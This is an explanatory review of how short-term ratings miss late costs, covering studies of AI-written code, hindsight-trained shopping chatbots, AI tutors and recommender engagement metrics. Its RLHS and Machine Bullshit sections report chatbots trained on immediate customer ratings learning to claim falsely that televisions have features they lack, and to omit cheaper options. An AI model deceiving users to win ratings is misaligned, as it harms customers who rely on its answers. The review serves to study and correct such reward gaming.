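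The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 in February 2026, mostly because the assistants were writing much more code. More than half of the tracked issues were less than three months old. The counts are approximate. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 14% were not real problems, and that the automatic check of whether an issue had survived was wrong in about 15% of cases.

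An issue that survives in the code is a warning sign, and only some of these issues ever cause harm. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, the agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable. The program would crash whenever it reached that line, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it. Another commit by Devin, from December 2024, added a request to a server without a time limit. The request is still in the code and does no harm as long as the server replies. Static analysis could have flagged both issues on the day they were committed.

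### The next developer's time

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how using AI to write code affects later work on that code. The participants were volunteers, 95% of them professional developers, and 151 completed the experiment. In the first phase, developers submitted 76 solutions to a task that involved adding a feature to a small Java web application. Those who preferred working with AI used it, and the others did not. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI, which meant first understanding someone else's code.

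Borg and colleagues found that developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, while those who extended unassisted code took 173. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. They also found no significant difference in the quality of the final code.

This is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned people to AI-assisted or unassisted code, but it was too small to rule out a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, enough to reliably detect only a large effect. A 38-minute slowdown would be about a fifth of the working time. Only a third of those assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so the medians exclude anyone who gave up. About half of all participants took breaks, and many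 of the recorded times are their own estimates.

The solutions were also small, with a median of 123 added lines with AI and 166 without. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and most of the participants who used AI relied on code completion and chat. Some let the AI write large parts of the solution, but nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The result is good evidence that a skilled developer can use AI for a modest feature without leaving an obvious burden for the next person who works on the code, but it provides little evidence about programs that agents have extended for a year.

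### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent tools and far more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the main program. The company gave the researchers data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

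Output per engineer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes among colleagues. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest controls. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

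The usual signs of poor code did not appear. Counting only merged requests barely changes the estimate, so colleagues seem to have accepted the extra work about as readily as before. Developers later *reverted*, or undid, about the same share of merged changes, and the rate of later fixes also stayed flat. The added requests were larger than earlier ones, so a flat rate per request means fewer reverts per line of code. These rates should have risen if AI-written code often failed within weeks.

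They would miss failures that take longer to appear, because much of the code was less than six months old when the data ended. The share of AI-authored requests rose most steeply after November 2025. A hard-coded year, for example, would stay correct until January, so nobody would have a reason to revert it before then.

A revert also depends on somebody noticing a fault, and people were checking code less closely. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's target was based on the number of merged pull requests, so it reflected the extra output but not the less careful human review.

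The same pattern appears in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace, though this gap disappears when weighted by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout. Only about half of that group's requests were reviewed even before agents were in use. A project's merge rate can therefore stay the same while a merge becomes weaker evidence that someone else reviewed the code.

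Heavier review adds work, but most of that work happens while the change is still under evaluation. The score doesn't include it because it falls on the reviewer, not the author. Less careful review is a warning sign of later problems, because it lets through faults that somebody might have caught.

### Code written and software released

Merged code must still be released before people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps grew to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months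 did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes, which would limit the amount of finished software even if every line of code were excellent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Roughly, this means that if AI output becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort. When the two are such poor substitutes, even unlimited free code produces a limited gain in finished software.

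The data also can't rule out poor quality. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they do not know whether the new apps are worse or users just need more time to find them. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases, or about 13 times as many lines per release. This could cause trouble later because, although much of that code may be temporary, whatever stays has to be maintained.

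### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things over different periods:

| Study | Who wrote the code | Measure of quality or cost | Time for costs to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, Miller and colleagues | Mostly small open-source teams | Warnings, complexity, later output | About six months or more |
| Liu and colleagues | Contributors to better-known open-source projects | Issues still in the code | From days to over nine months |
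| Borg and colleagues | Volunteers, nearly all professionals | The next developer's time | One later task |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Engineers at one company | Reverts and later fixes | Under a year for most of the code |
| Demirer and colleagues | GitHub developers at all activity levels | Releases and use of new apps | Three months after an app's launch |

The negative findings come mainly from static analysis, and the reassuring ones come from what people later did with the code. Both can be true because a program can collect hundreds of warnings about naming and unused variables without slowing anyone down. Similarly, tangled code in SlopCodeBench barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint. In a rough count of new warnings in the Cursor projects, style and tidiness accounted for most of the increase. Logic errors also rose, but only from about 7.6 to 9.7 per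 project per month.

Developers' skill probably matters too. One participant in the experiment by Borg and colleagues, with 30 years' experience, compared the AI to a knowledgeable but lazy partner and had to keep prompting it to follow current practice. A less experienced developer might have accepted its first answer. But experience can't explain everything, because the studies also differ in their tools, programs and review rules, and none of them varied only the developers' skill.

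Only a few of the findings concern late costs. The experiment found no reliable increase in the time the next developer took, and rates of reverts and later fixes did not rise at the company. The estimated slowdown in the Cursor projects would also be a late cost, but the estimate depends on a statistical model and on an increase in complexity that appears under only one of two reasonable methods. The individual crashes that Liu and colleagues describe are late costs, though human programmers also cause such crashes by forgetting to define variables.

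Warnings, complexity, surviving code smells and hurried reviews are only possible signs of later problems, and nobody has shown that they predict later failures in AI-written code. For now, the evidence from live projects suggests that AI-written code has not caused widespread trouble within its first few months, but there is almost no evidence about what happens after a year or two.

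## Advice rated before its results are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using the judgements of simulated customers. They varied whether the customers judged the advice before or after learning what they had bought. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for code, by training the same model once on an early score and once on a late one.

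Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions has that resolution. None does, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. If it says that none does, the customer leaves with nothing and is probably a little disappointed. If it claims that two of them do, the customer buys one and leaves happy. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation at this point, before the television arrives. The false answer earns the higher rating, so training makes such answers more common. In one of the paper's transcripts, a model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did. The same model, trained on later ratings instead, answered that none of the three qualified.

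Liang and colleagues scored each customer's decision by its *true utility*. This is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The *foresight value* of a conversation is the utility that the customer expects when it ends. The *hindsight value* is the utility that actually follows, which in practice a simulator has to estimate. Both are averages over the possible states of the world, s, such as the television having 8K or not:

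foresight value = Σ b(s)U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s)U(s)

U(s) is the utility of the customer's decision if s is true. The two values differ only in how they weight U(s). One uses b(s), the probability that the customer gives to s after the conversation, and the other uses w(s), the probability that the simulator gives to s. The chatbot's answer can change b, but it can't change w as long as the simulator sees what the customer bought and not the conversation.

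In an example with invented numbers, the false answer leaves the customer 95% sure of getting 8K at the lowest price. The purchase then has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, compared with 0 for leaving with nothing, so the false answer scores higher. If the customer instead waits for a simulator that is wrong 20% of the time about whether a television has 8K, the purchase has a hindsight value of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. The honest answer then scores higher, as it would with any error rate below 50%.

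An imperfect simulator can still help. Liang and colleagues point out that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so raising false hopes doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. But the chatbot also influences what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly represents most cheap televisions as having 8K, training will favour recommending them, just as training with any other reward model favours whatever that model overrates.

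A rating also still misses everything that happens after the simulated outcome ends. Liang and colleagues prove that if the outcome runs for N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the best and worst reward in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. It shrinks only because the formula discounts later effects. Anyone who gives nearly full weight to a harm ten years away needs a γ very close to 1, and the simulation must then run for a very long time.

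### Training on early and late ratings

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. Each scenario offered three products from one of ten categories, and each product had a price and eight features. The simulated customer talked to chatbots from two shops and chose the shop with the better service. Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 such choices. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

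They used two main training methods. PPO fits a reward model to the choices and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly from the recorded choices. The results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, are:

| Method | When the customer judged the advice | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
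| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | +0.18 |

When customers judged the advice before the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable, since no decision can score below −1. The same happened with Llama-3-8B and with advice on restaurants and online courses. Simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own model was less accurate than with the 70B model, but it still turned a large loss into a small gain.

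PPO did more damage than DPO. One likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and can find ones that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set.

Hindsight training did not make the chatbots fully honest. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One at $950 and another at $770 both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Customers in this version of the training learned only about the product they had bought, so this customer would never find out that they could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the customer sees full information about all three products, which would expose the omission.

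In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked more closely at the chatbots trained on early ratings. They varied the information given to the chatbot about the cheapest product in each scenario, where the incentive to make a false claim is strongest. When the information showed that the product lacked the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

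After training, the model still seemed to have the relevant information about the products, but its claims to customers followed its beliefs much less closely. The researchers measured those beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the facts and using the probabilities of its answers. This does not show that the model predicted the customer's later disappointment. Statements that were true but misleading also became more harmful. They were associated with a fall in true utility of 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before, and checking each statement's accuracy would miss them.

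### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on early ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Ten people used each version in each of ten scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, called a *hindsight rating* because it came after they had seen how the advised decision turned out. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

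| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference in true utility is 0.59, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.80 if the participants are treated as independent. The immediate ratings did not show this difference, so a company that compared the two chatbots by asking customers at the end of the chat would have found them equally good.

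But early ratings select for false claims only if people rate those claims higher, and these participants rated the two chatbots about the same, which leaves a gap in the argument. The preferences used in training came from a language model playing the customer. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority in only 75% of scenarios would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

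Ten scenarios are also a narrow basis for conclusions about advice in general. The chatbots were small and date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has published the same comparison for a leading model of 2026. No independent group appears to have replicated the result either.

The outcomes in these experiments were unusually easy to know, because the shop's table showed during the conversation whether the television had 8K. A rater with access to that table could have marked down the false answer at once, much as a programmer could have spotted the typed-in year. Advice about a pension or a career is harder to judge because no such table exists, and a simulator would have to predict what happens over many years. A shop could also wait to see which products customers return and train on that, but the feedback would be slower.

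*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses hindsight over a much shorter period. The method shows the model the user's next message, such as a complaint that it ignored an instruction to answer only yes or no, and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training discourages them. This catches mistakes that a user notices straight away, but it would miss the false claim about the television, because the customer's next message would probably be a thank-you.

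### Help that raises practice scores and lowers exam scores

Unlike a customer who soon discovers that a television lacks 8K, students may not notice that they have learned less than they could have. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in 2025.

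The experiment took place during four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both scores counted towards their grades. Only the practice period differed between groups. One group of classes had notes and textbooks. A second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, a version of GPT-4 prompted with the correct solution, common student mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

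The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, shown here out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base, compared with notes only | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with notes only | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 |

The 95% interval for the exam loss with GPT Base runs from about 1 to 10 points, so there probably was a loss, but it may have been small. GPT Tutor avoided most or all of the harm but didn't raise exam scores. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. If the school had asked them to rate the two assistants, their answers would have been as uninformative as the shoppers' immediate ratings.

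Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" But GPT Base may also have taught students wrong methods, since it answered that question correctly only 51% of the time. The evidence for this second explanation is mixed. Errors of logic, by far the most common kind, had no clear link to a larger exam loss. On problems where GPT Base made no errors, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The results for GPT Tutor can't separate the two explanations, because it both withheld answers and had the correct solutions.

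### Later studies of unaided performance

A newer experiment rules out wrong answers as an explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half the people had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had the solution to each problem and would give it on request. They then lost the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

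Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people who had worked alone but only six who had the assistant, since weak participants could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 667 people, based exclusions on a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 6-point gap is the better estimate. The abstract also reports lower performance and more giving up in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

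In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This agrees with the GPT Tutor results but is weaker evidence, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

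Other studies disagree about whether help lowers later performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an assistant while learning had no significant effect on scores in a later unaided test. Feedback that prompted participants to reflect on their own learning led them to ask for fewer complete solutions and raised their test scores, while a reward for effort did neither. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews earlier work, including an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which access to AI reduced people's mastery of an unfamiliar programming library and another study that found no later loss of skill.

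The studies agree more on a weaker claim, that performance with AI poorly predicts performance without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and those who had asked for AI help later solved 0.22 fewer per minute on their own than their assisted results predicted. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that players of a board game did clearly better with an assistant but had no reliable advantage afterwards without it. Among those who had help, assisted and unaided scores were negatively correlated (−0.31). Weaker players may have relied more on the assistant, so the correlation doesn't show that the help made them worse.

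Most of these tests came soon after the help ended. The school exam was in the same session as the practice, and each of the two fractions experiments lasted about 15 minutes in total. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, using data from a commercial mathematics platform. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the result depends on comparing problems that are easier to hand to a chatbot with problems that are harder to hand over, with and without supervision. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

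### What training on practice scores would add

Nobody trained the assistants in these experiments on the practice scores. In the school, the harm came from how students used a general-purpose model. That result shows that helpful answers can cause harm later but, unlike the shopping experiments, it doesn't show that training selected for that harm.

Training on practice scores would not necessarily produce a more harmful tutor. A developer choosing between GPT Base and GPT Tutor on practice scores alone would have picked GPT Tutor, the less harmful of the two. But an assistant that had the teachers' solutions and handed them over would probably beat both, because students could copy every answer. The assistant in the experiments by Liu and colleagues worked in much the same way, and a system trained to raise practice scores could easily learn to do the same. In a school, this would be fairly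 easy to prevent, since the developer could instead score the tutor by how well students do on the exam at the end of the session.

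## Recommenders: clicks now, satisfaction later

A video site or social network has no test that shows whether people were glad they spent the evening there. It mostly has data on what they do, so it trains its *recommender*, the system that chooses and orders what each person sees, on *engagement signals*. These are quickly measured user reactions, such as a click, a minute of viewing or, for a chatbot, a thumbs-up.

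The recommender first predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, like it or share it, using models trained on past behaviour. It then combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical score as a weighted sum:

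score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

With invented weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 10 for a share, a post with a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. Real systems often add hundreds more terms and adjustments.

This process has two evaluation windows. The prediction models learn from reactions that mostly arrive within seconds or minutes. When engineers change the weights, they usually test the new ranking on a random group of users for a week or two before launching it. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests of all kinds a year, so there are many chances for a change that looks good only at first to be launched. A ranking change's effect on a social network's number of daily users takes about a month to reach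 half its final size. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, it has reached only a little over a quarter of it after two weeks.

### A ranking that wins its test

Suppose 1,000 people use a video site. Each clicks on eight videos a week, and 0.5% of them leave for good every week. A new ranking favours videos with misleading thumbnails. People now click on ten videos a week, but more of them get annoyed, and 1.5% leave every week. These invented figures give:

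| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the first two weeks | 15,960 | 19,850 |
| Users left after a year | 771 | 456 |
| Clicks in the first week of the second year | 6,164 | 4,557 |

If misleading thumbnails attract clicks, a model trained on clicks will put videos with those thumbnails first. The new ranking gets 24% more clicks than the old one in a two-week test and stays ahead for 23 weeks, but by the start of the second year it gets 26% fewer clicks a week than the old one.

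A careful company could spot the problem early, because after two weeks 990 users remain with the old ranking and 970 with the new one. Real differences are usually much smaller and slower to appear, so several companies ran far longer experiments.

### Late costs that companies found in their own figures

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether poor adverts teach people to ignore adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team measured this. An ordinary test shows two groups different adverts, so any difference in clicking combines the direct effect of those adverts with what people have learned. At the end of a test, which usually lasted about three months, the team therefore showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had seen before.

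To track how people's willingness to click changed over time, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, also showed the new adverts to a different random group each day. These groups saw the same adverts as the long-term group but hadn't had time to get used to them. In tests of ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level and then settled. They traced the drift to the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked on, including how relevant the adverts were and how good the linked page was.

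Google acted on these studies. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which adverts appear to account for their long-run effect on users. It also cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked at Google, say this was good for the business as well as for users. They also trained a model to predict the long-run effect from early measures of quality, much like a reward model that predicts late costs. The model had very little training data because each three-month study supplied a single data point.

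*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer experiment, which the music service Pandora ran on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups of about 1.8 million people each got a different advert schedule, and a comparison group of 18 million kept the usual one. The group with the most adverts heard 84% more an hour than the group with the fewest. By the end, the group with the most had 2% fewer weekly listeners than the comparison group, while the group with the fewest had 1% more. Each extra advert per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1%.

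The effect took 12 to 15 months to settle, and a test of a month or two would have shown only about a third of it. Missing the rest might not have changed Pandora's decision, though. A 10% increase in adverts per hour lowered listening by about 0.2% at first and 0.7% eventually, so the total number of adverts heard would rise by about 9.8% in the short run and 9.2% in the long run. If advertisers kept paying the same price per advert, the later drop in listening would barely reduce the gain in advertising revenue. Goli and colleagues agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the results meant for its policy, so they don't report what it changed. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users over 18 months, in which listening again took over a year to stabilize.

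At Facebook and YouTube, some effects changed direction. Sigerson and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collected these examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends people only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more items seen after a month | Less activity after two years |
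| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |

In each case, a company that trusted the early figure would have given up later use for a small early gain. The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues pointed out that reversals make more interesting reading, so such cases are probably less common than the literature suggests.

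Meta, Facebook's parent company, later reduced notifications on Instagram too. Instagram's earlier system chose notifications people were likely to click. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that chose the ones that would most change what people did. It sent far fewer notifications without reducing engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a further change, which made notifications more varied, again reduced their number and raised engagement rates.

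In one expert's example of Goodhart's law, engagement on a platform after seven days had predicted engagement after sixty. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then no longer predict engagement after sixty days.

YouTube's best-known change came on 15 March 2012, when its recommender began to favour viewing time over clicks. In early 2011 its engineers had used machine learning to maximize the number of videos people clicked on, and views had shot up, according to Business Insider. But YouTube later explained that this rewarded videos people clicked on and then abandoned. By May 2012, views were 28% lower than in December, MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012) reported. People watched an average of 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing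 time spent watching as opposed to clicks* noted that total time on the site had also dropped.

YouTube later reported that retention rose in the long run. The evidence is weaker than in the other cases because these figures compare the site before and after the change, not two randomly assigned groups. The 28% drop is also measured from December, so the March change can't explain all of it.

After YouTube switched to viewing time, its evaluation of a recommendation lasted until the viewer stopped watching. That was long enough to penalize a misleading thumbnail, but not to show whether somebody regretted watching for three hours. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly from surveys, shares and likes.

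Companies are still looking for better early signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring a subject in depth predicted whether people kept coming back, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading. People also returned two to three hours sooner after longer sessions. As with the streaming service, free time could explain both the longer sessions and the quicker returns, and neither shows that people enjoyed themselves.

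### Why more use can mean less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cares only about its users can harm them if it treats what they do as what they want. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, which the host then refills. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

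In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After every item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Every item also takes up time that the user could have spent on something worth W. The average length of a session and the user's average welfare are then

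length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user watches only because the impulsive side keeps going. If welfare would be negative, the reflective side foresees this and the user stays away.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and let the platform make its content more and more tempting:

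| Chance that the impulsive side carries on (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero welfare. In this example, that happens at p = 10/11, with 20 items per session. The platform could also get 20-item sessions by leaving p at 0 and making content that holds the reflective side's interest for longer (q = 0.95), which would give the user a welfare of 20. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

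Tempting content can raise welfare up to a point. If each item's value also rises with p, from 2 towards 3, welfare climbs from 10 to about 14.7 before it falls. Maximizing session length still reduces welfare to zero.

The model assumes that users know how a visit will turn out on average, so they never end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. This is too optimistic, because real people may misjudge how visits will turn out or find it hard to stay away. The model also treats the reflective side's preferences as the true ones, which is debatable, since someone who meant to read a book but watched silly videos instead may still have had a good evening.

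A longer test might not solve this problem. A user with a welfare of 1 keeps coming back, so measuring use for a year would give a company much the same result as measuring it for a week.

### What people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order.

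Twitter's ranking chose posts that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). The posts also made people feel worse about that side (by 0.17). People did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. The study covers what people would have seen at the top of their feeds, so it doesn't show how months of such posts affect anyone.

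People could report the mismatch as soon as they had read a post, so it was not a late cost. Platforms can therefore survey users about individual items and add the answers to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys. Most users never answer them, so platforms train models to predict the answers. At one platform, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

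Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what each person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Asking users what they want does not measure the effect on people they argue with or vote against.

### Leaving a platform or changing its feed

If people use a platform more than is good for them, they should feel better after leaving it. An experiment on Facebook, which Newport describes in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*, supports this. Participants who deactivated their accounts gained an average of 60 minutes a day and spent some of that time with friends and family. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved slightly, by about 25–40% of the effect usually credited to therapy. They also planned to use Facebook much less afterwards.

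Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum asked half of about 300 volunteers to use Facebook less, but not to quit. Newport reports in *More evidence of Facebook's negative impact* that this group became more satisfied with life and had fewer depressive symptoms, and that the effects lasted through a three-month follow-up.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about recommenders. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own well-being, so those who expected to feel better may have said they did. Leaving Facebook also removes adverts, arguments and friends' holiday photographs altogether, so any change in well-being may not be due to how the site ranks them.

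Experiments that change only the feed test the recommender more directly. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mostly by time. Over three months, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues report that people in a Twitter group that had been kept on a time-ordered feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The time-ordered feeds didn't catch up with the ordinary feeds, even over months or years. They should have eventually if engagement ranking generally drove people away, as in the example of the misleading thumbnails. But the ordinary feeds also included quality terms and other adjustments, so this is evidence for the whole mixture and not for ranking by clicks alone. The time-ordered feed wasn't clearly healthier either, since it increased the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on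 Instagram.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. The simplest explanation is that ranking has little effect on any of them. Experiments may also miss harm that takes years to build up or that comes from other people's feeds, which don't change when one person's does. If engagement ranking makes a whole country angrier, for example, people given time-ordered feeds still live among those angrier people. There is no good evidence yet on how large such an effect is.

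### Who bears the late cost

Google and Pandora could find their late costs because those costs came back to them as fewer clicks on adverts and fewer hours of listening. The late value L from the earlier model of selection can be split in two:

L = L_own + L_others,

where L_own is the late effect on whoever does the measuring, and L_others is the late effect on everyone else. A longer evaluation window brings L_own into the score. L_others stays out, however long the experiment runs, unless somebody measures it separately.

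Measuring over a longer period can still help users if what harms them later also tends to harm the company. Misleading thumbnails annoy viewers and eventually drive them away, so a company that looks a year ahead will avoid such thumbnails out of self-interest. But a habit that users regret harms them later while benefiting the company, so a company that measures use for a year has more reason to encourage the habit than one that measures it for a week.

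Pandora is a mild example of such a conflict. More adverts led more listeners to buy its advert-free subscription, then $4.99 a month. This brought the company revenue, but some listeners were paying to avoid a nuisance. In the later experiment, according to Goli and colleagues, varying the number of adverts by listener could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, though possibly at the listeners' expense. An 18-month window made it easier to find the policy that was best for Pandora.

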